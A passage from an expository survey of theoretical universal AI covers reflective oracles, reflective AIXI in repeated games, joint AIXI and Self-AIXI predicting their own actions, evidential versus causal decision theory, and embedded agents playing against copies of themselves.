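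Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries and, at stage k, assigns tentative answer probabilities to the first k of them, in multiples of 2^−k. It runs the programs for k steps and rejects any assignment that already breaks a rule. When no extension works, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage allows only finitely many assignments, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often. Wyeth and Hutter consider limit computability an underappreciated advantage because it gives reflective AIXI a randomised procedure that can be stopped at any time. Nobody has shown that such a procedure exists for AIXI's exact rule.

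### From prediction to equilibrium

With this class, Wyeth and colleagues prove the result expected from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If all players of a known, computable repeated game maximise expected reward under a mixture of all strategies that use the oracle, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had suggested this without constructing the class of strategies or giving a full proof.

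Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates his third condition. Suppose all programs that use the oracle are numbered, and a contrary strategy for two actions checks in cycle t what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and in the cycle with that number the contrary strategy certainly acts differently. So no deterministic strategy in the class always takes an action that the contrary strategy might take.

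Dean Foster and Peyton Young raise an objection that is harder to dismiss. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Adding small random amounts from a continuous range to the payoffs gives exact ties probability zero, so the players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle can fill in missing probability to make the values tie exactly. This is a valid defence of the theorem, but it means that the players' random behaviour depends on a very exact adjustment by the oracle.

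A grain of truth does not ensure that players respond optimally to each other when they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give two players of matching pennies dogmatic priors, under which any departure from a fixed routine probably leads to reward 0 forever. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's routine, but their priors keep them from trying, even though both predict their percepts correctly.

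Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores more. If every player uses it, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The game can be any computable one and need not have repeated rounds, and the players don't need to know that other players exist. Leike and colleagues stated this theorem for two actions. It was extended to any finite number of actions by Wyeth and colleagues, who added that the prior weights must sum to 1. If the weights sum to less than 1, as AIXI's usual weights do, a player drawing an environment from them might draw nothing.

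The players still may not learn how others would respond to actions they never take. The post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* accepts that reflective oracles show the problem is solvable, but objects that Thompson sampling gives up many horizons of reward before it converges. Exploration can also lead into traps, as noted earlier.

### What the oracle assumes

All players must consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and two drivers with different ones might expect each other to keep to different sides of the road. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical but find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. An agent that uses the oracle only for its own reasoning needs a weaker assumption, since its guarantees also hold in environments that don't use an oracle.

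Real agents have no such oracle. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor expect that real systems will need uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict one another, because they can't finish the calculations that would determine what another program does. Reflective AIXI never faces that problem. Its oracle is limit computable, but the algorithm that approximates it may need any amount of time and memory before its guesses are good. One reflective AIXI can't outthink another by calculating faster, and neither can run out of time before it has to act. Wyeth and Hutter regard this lack of computational limits as the model's one serious limitation, and they leave open how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program.

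## What changes when the agent predicts its own actions too?

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents as powerful as itself, but it still takes its own actions as inputs and assigns them no probability. An agent could instead apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including its own actions. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call this the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent. They add that researchers usually assumed this approach would fail but hadn't proved it.

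### A distribution over whole histories

Let λ be a hypothesis about the whole history. It gives a probability λ(a | h) for the next action as well as a probability λ(e | h a) for the next percept. The joint mixture is

ξ_J(h) = Σ w_λ λ(h),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures on histories. Joint AIXI predicts percepts with ξ_J(e | h a) and plans ahead as AIXI does, choosing the best action at every future step. It doesn't use the mixture's predictions of its own actions to decide what it will do, but they affect its beliefs. When the agent considers action a after history h, Bayes' rule gives

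w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ξ_J(a | h).

AIXI's weights change only when a percept arrives, but the weights of an agent that predicts its own actions also change when it conditions on an action. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of generous machines, whose left lever pays a coin with probability 0.8, and stingy ones, whose left lever pays a coin with probability 0.2. It ships the generous machines with agents that pull left with probability 0.9, and the stingy ones with agents that pull left with probability 0.3. An agent that considers pulling left gives the generous machine a weight of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 and expects a coin with probability 0.65. If it treated the action as an input, the weights would stay equal and it would expect a coin with probability 0.5.

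### Is an action evidence?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason in this way. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory judges it by its effects and leaves beliefs about everything else unchanged. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the difference with a hidden state s that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The probability of the next percept e is

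- Σ_s P(s | h a) · P(e | s, h a) for an evidential agent,
- Σ_s P(s | h) · P(e | s, h a) for a causal agent.

Both agents treat past actions as evidence about s. They differ only over the action they are considering.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent can pet a kitten, which raises its utility by 1. Half of all agents have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10. Infected agents pet kittens with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, but petting doesn't cause infection. The table gives the values for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time.

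| Problem | Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Take only the opaque box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb | Take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Leave it alone | −2 | −5 |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, the evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem, because agents who take one box end up richer. The causal agent does better in the kitten problem, because petting the kitten adds 1 to an agent's utility whether or not the agent is infected. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

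An evidential agent with several decisions ahead of it must also choose how much of its future behaviour to count as evidence. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. In one version of this problem, an agent that counts only its next action, as Joint AIXI does, values staying away from the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the fee. An agent that counts its whole policy treats the fact that it would refuse to pet a kitten as a sign of health, and values staying away at −3.5.

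A distribution over histories is enough to calculate the evidential values, but not the causal ones. Suppose the kitten problem had no hidden state, and sickness were a chance event with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 otherwise. Every history would keep its probability, but the causal values would become −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so the causal agent would now leave the kitten alone. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question which uncertainty a modeller should put in the hidden state.

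AIXI avoids the question because its environments take actions as inputs, so whoever defines ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) has already decided what each action would bring about. For Newcomb's problem, that person must choose between the two columns of the table before the agent starts to calculate.

### An environment that repeats each action

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's mixture ξ learns this whatever the agent does. The true environment μ gives every percept probability 1, so by dominance ξ never gives the percepts a total probability below w_μ.

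Some infinite sequence of actions provably makes the product of the joint mixture's percept predictions tend to zero. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate the environment, and the usual error bound is lost.

The usual proof breaks down because a joint hypothesis has to predict the actions too. The hypothesis "actions are fair coin tosses and percepts copy them" predicts every percept perfectly, but its probability halves in each cycle because of the actions. A second hypothesis might give each actual action probability 0.9 and each correct percept only 0.6. Its probability is multiplied by 0.54 in each cycle, so after 100 cycles it has grown by a factor of about 2,200 relative to that of the first. A hypothesis that combined the second's action predictions with perfect copying would do better still. But the action predictions of a lower semicomputable distribution need not be lower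 semicomputable, so this combination may be missing from the class.

This alone doesn't prove that the predictions fail on any particular sequence. To show such a failure, Wyeth and Hutter rely on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. It shows that Solomonoff's mixture doesn't become certain of the repeated bits in a sequence where every second bit repeats the one before. The sequence can't be computable, since the mixture learns every computable sequence.

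Rescaling the joint mixture, so that its predictions for the next symbol always add up to 1, restores learning in this case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in M that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

Together the two results show that the original mixture's persistent error is missing probability. The rescaled predictions converge to 1 on the troublesome sequence, so the wrong reward's probability must vanish relative to the correct one's. For example, if the mixture gives the correct reward probability 0.7 and the wrong reward 0.001, the other 0.299 is missing, and rescaling raises the 0.7 to about 0.999. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the agent keeps overestimating its risk of dying in a harmless environment.

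The repair gives a weaker guarantee than AIXI's. It does not bound the total error, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to stochastic environments, though they leave the question open.

The failure is also less damaging than it may seem, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own and may never produce such a sequence. The best policy in this environment is to choose 1 forever, which would produce a history of ones. A short program computes that history, so the joint mixture would soon predict it almost perfectly. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The usual theorems don't answer the question, because joint AIXI's actions are too hard to compute for its own history to belong to its hypothesis class.

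Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that takes the percept predictions λ(e | h a) from every joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one, so it learns the action-repeating environment. A hypothesis in this mixture can still base its percept predictions on a link between actions and hidden facts, but it gains weight only by predicting percepts. They think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture that takes actions as inputs.

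### Self-AIXI

An agent can also predict its actions separately from its percepts. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed Self-AIXI, which keeps AIXI's mixture ξ of environments and adds a mixture ζ (zeta) of policies. The agent updates the environments' weights on percepts and the policies' weights on its own actions. Its rule is

a_t = argmax_a V_ξ^ζ(h_(t−1) a).

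AIXI's rule uses V_ξ^∗ instead of V_ξ^ζ. AIXI assumes that it will act optimally after the current action, while Self-AIXI assumes that it will act as its self-model ζ predicts.

An agent with two pulls on the lever machine from the first section might know the machine but expect to choose its second lever by a fair coin toss. It then values starting with the left lever at 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 1.07 coins and starting with the right lever at 1.05, so it pulls left. On the second pull, it takes the better lever instead of tossing a coin, so it earns 1.22 coins on average, more than its self-model predicted. Over many such rounds, the agent would update its self-model from the record to predict that it picks the better lever, and it would use this prediction when calculating later values.

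Some successful learning programs work similarly. MuZero, for example, searches ahead for good moves and trains its policy to predict what the search will choose, which saves computation later. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical account of this practice. They compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

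Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI's value under ξ approaches AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. One of the proof's two assumptions about the agent is that its own policy has positive weight in ζ. Catt and colleagues give no class of policies for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct one.

The other assumption, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits the agent's expected shortfall from the best value. If the agent's next action were always the one that leaves the largest shortfall, the expected shortfall must still be less than 1/γ times what it is after the agent's own choice, or about 1.11 times for γ = 0.9. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic classes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion,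 and gives an example in which it fails.

In the example, an agent stands on an island and wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.6, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent's self-model assigns a probability of 0.5 to swimming, jumping in is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. It would certainly swim once in the water, because swimming has the higher value, but it never jumps and so never learns this. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim. This resembles the problem of the doubtful left lever, except that the agent's doubts are about itself.

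Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making Self-AIXI choose a random action with a small probability τ. With τ = 0.01 and two actions, the agent on the island jumps by accident about once in 200 cycles. After jumping, it swims with probability 0.995. As with AIQI, the constant exploration makes the agent's estimates accurate even for actions it would normally avoid.

The rest of the proof extends the result from single actions to whole policies. The agent's shortfall now is at most what it loses by its current choice, plus γ times its expected shortfall one cycle later on the best path. Applying this bound 44 times with γ = 0.9 shrinks the last term below 0.01. If no single choice along the way loses more than 0.001, the other terms also add up to less than 0.01, so the total shortfall is below 0.02. The agent still needs positive weight on its own policy, and its random actions are still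 risky, since about one accidental jump in 200 ends with the agent sinking.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and about its environment never influence each other. Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a framework by Meulemans and colleagues, connects them. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts, like the joint hypotheses λ above. An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about its environment, and a percept can change its beliefs about its own policy.

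The main difference from joint AIXI is that the class of universes contains the universe in which the agent acts. Meulemans and colleagues construct such classes in two ways, one with reflective oracles and one with a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

If the true universe has positive weight in the agent's prior, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of the entire future, including its own actions, merge with the true probabilities. This also follows from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The condition is more delicate than AIXI's because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the prior. Changing a weight can therefore change what the agent has to predict, whereas AIXI's true environment stays the same whatever prior its designers choose.

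The connection between self and world also affects how fast the agent learns. Suppose the agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, and its environment consists of an exact copy of the agent and 50 bits of other machinery. Describing policy and environment separately takes 100 + 150 = 250 bits. A joint description can include the program once and add, say, 10 bits to use it twice, which takes 160 bits. Saving these 90 bits lowers the upper bound on total prediction error by about 62. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes always connects policy and environment to some degree, because universes with similar agents are easier to describe. They caution that the upper bound doesn't imply a lower bound, so the actual errors may shrink by less.

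If an embedded agent's prior makes its policy and environment independent, it acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so any difference in behaviour comes from beliefs that link the two.

### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the effect such beliefs can have. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

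A causal agent gives its twin some fixed probability q of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q, so it always defects. An evidential agent instead uses the probability that the twin does the same as it does. If that probability is p whichever action it takes, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. It therefore cooperates when p is above 3/4, which includes the case of an exact copy, where p is 1.

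The agent can favor cooperation without believing that its choice influences the twin. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first universe's weight rises to 0.9, and the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the twin cooperates with probability 0.18. Cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. The players' moves are independent within each universe, so they are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

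Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for treating an agent's own actions as evidence. Doing so allows cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and today's large AI models also estimate conditional probabilities without distinguishing them from the effects of an intervention. Neither reason solves the kitten problem, in which an agent that treats its actions as evidence gives up a harmless benefit.

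They also prove that, in longer interactions, play comes close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium when each agent's true universe has positive weight. In such an equilibrium, every agent responds optimally to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices, and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates never sees what its twin would do if the agent defected. The agent may be right that the twin would defect too, but the convergence theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only actions the agent takes. Two agents could keep cooperating because they believe in a link between their actions that doesn't exist, just as a dogmatic AIXI can keep avoiding a lever that would have given it a reward.

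### Prediction and control

Joint hypotheses can express some facts that the function ν can't. In the earlier example, a weight falls on the agent's computer if the agent pulls the right lever first, and the computer can then only output "left". A joint hypothesis can assign probability 1 to left pulls after the weight falls and still have the right lever give a reward. The agent can also treat a strange action, such as a senseless left pull, as evidence that its computer is damaged.

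Whether this knowledge protects the agent depends on how it plans. Joint AIXI assumes that it will choose all its future actions, so it would still drop the weight, as AIXI does. The fully planning agent of Meulemans and colleagues would also drop it, because it ignores its self-model when it looks for the best policy. An agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on its self-model would expect one coin if it starts with the right lever and two if it starts with the left, provided it has learned what the fall does.

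A cleaning robot at a nuclear disaster site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth combines the joint distribution with a reflective oracle and one-step planning so that the agent can learn how often its actions go wrong. If the faults give every action at least some fixed positive probability, and the oracle's programs can reproduce the environment, the agent and the faults, then the agent's estimates converge to the true values of its actions with the faults included.

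An agent that doubts its future actions can learn that radiation corrupts them, but it can also have the swimmer's problem and doubt that it will swim. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable. The same post includes an attempted proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but according to an added note, the proof is broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

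For agents that plan every future action, the environment can still be treated as a function from histories and actions to percept probabilities. Once the mixture has updated on each action, ξ_J(e | h a) is such a function. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary agent certain that this function was its environment would behave identically, but they reply that the embedded agent remains uncertain about which universe it is in. That uncertainty matters if the agent uses it to explore, as in Thompson sampling.

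A universe in this framework still contains only what appears in one agent's record. Two universes that give every history the same probability are the same hypothesis, even if the vault holds a diamond in one and a picture in the other. The record also omits the agent's own computation, so no single universe can describe Soares's game with the heat-sensitive box for both of its agents, which act alike but compute differently. Wyeth considers the game a poor objection because an agent that controls its own computation would learn how thinking affects its percepts. That reply works only if the choice to think less is one of the agent's recorded actions.
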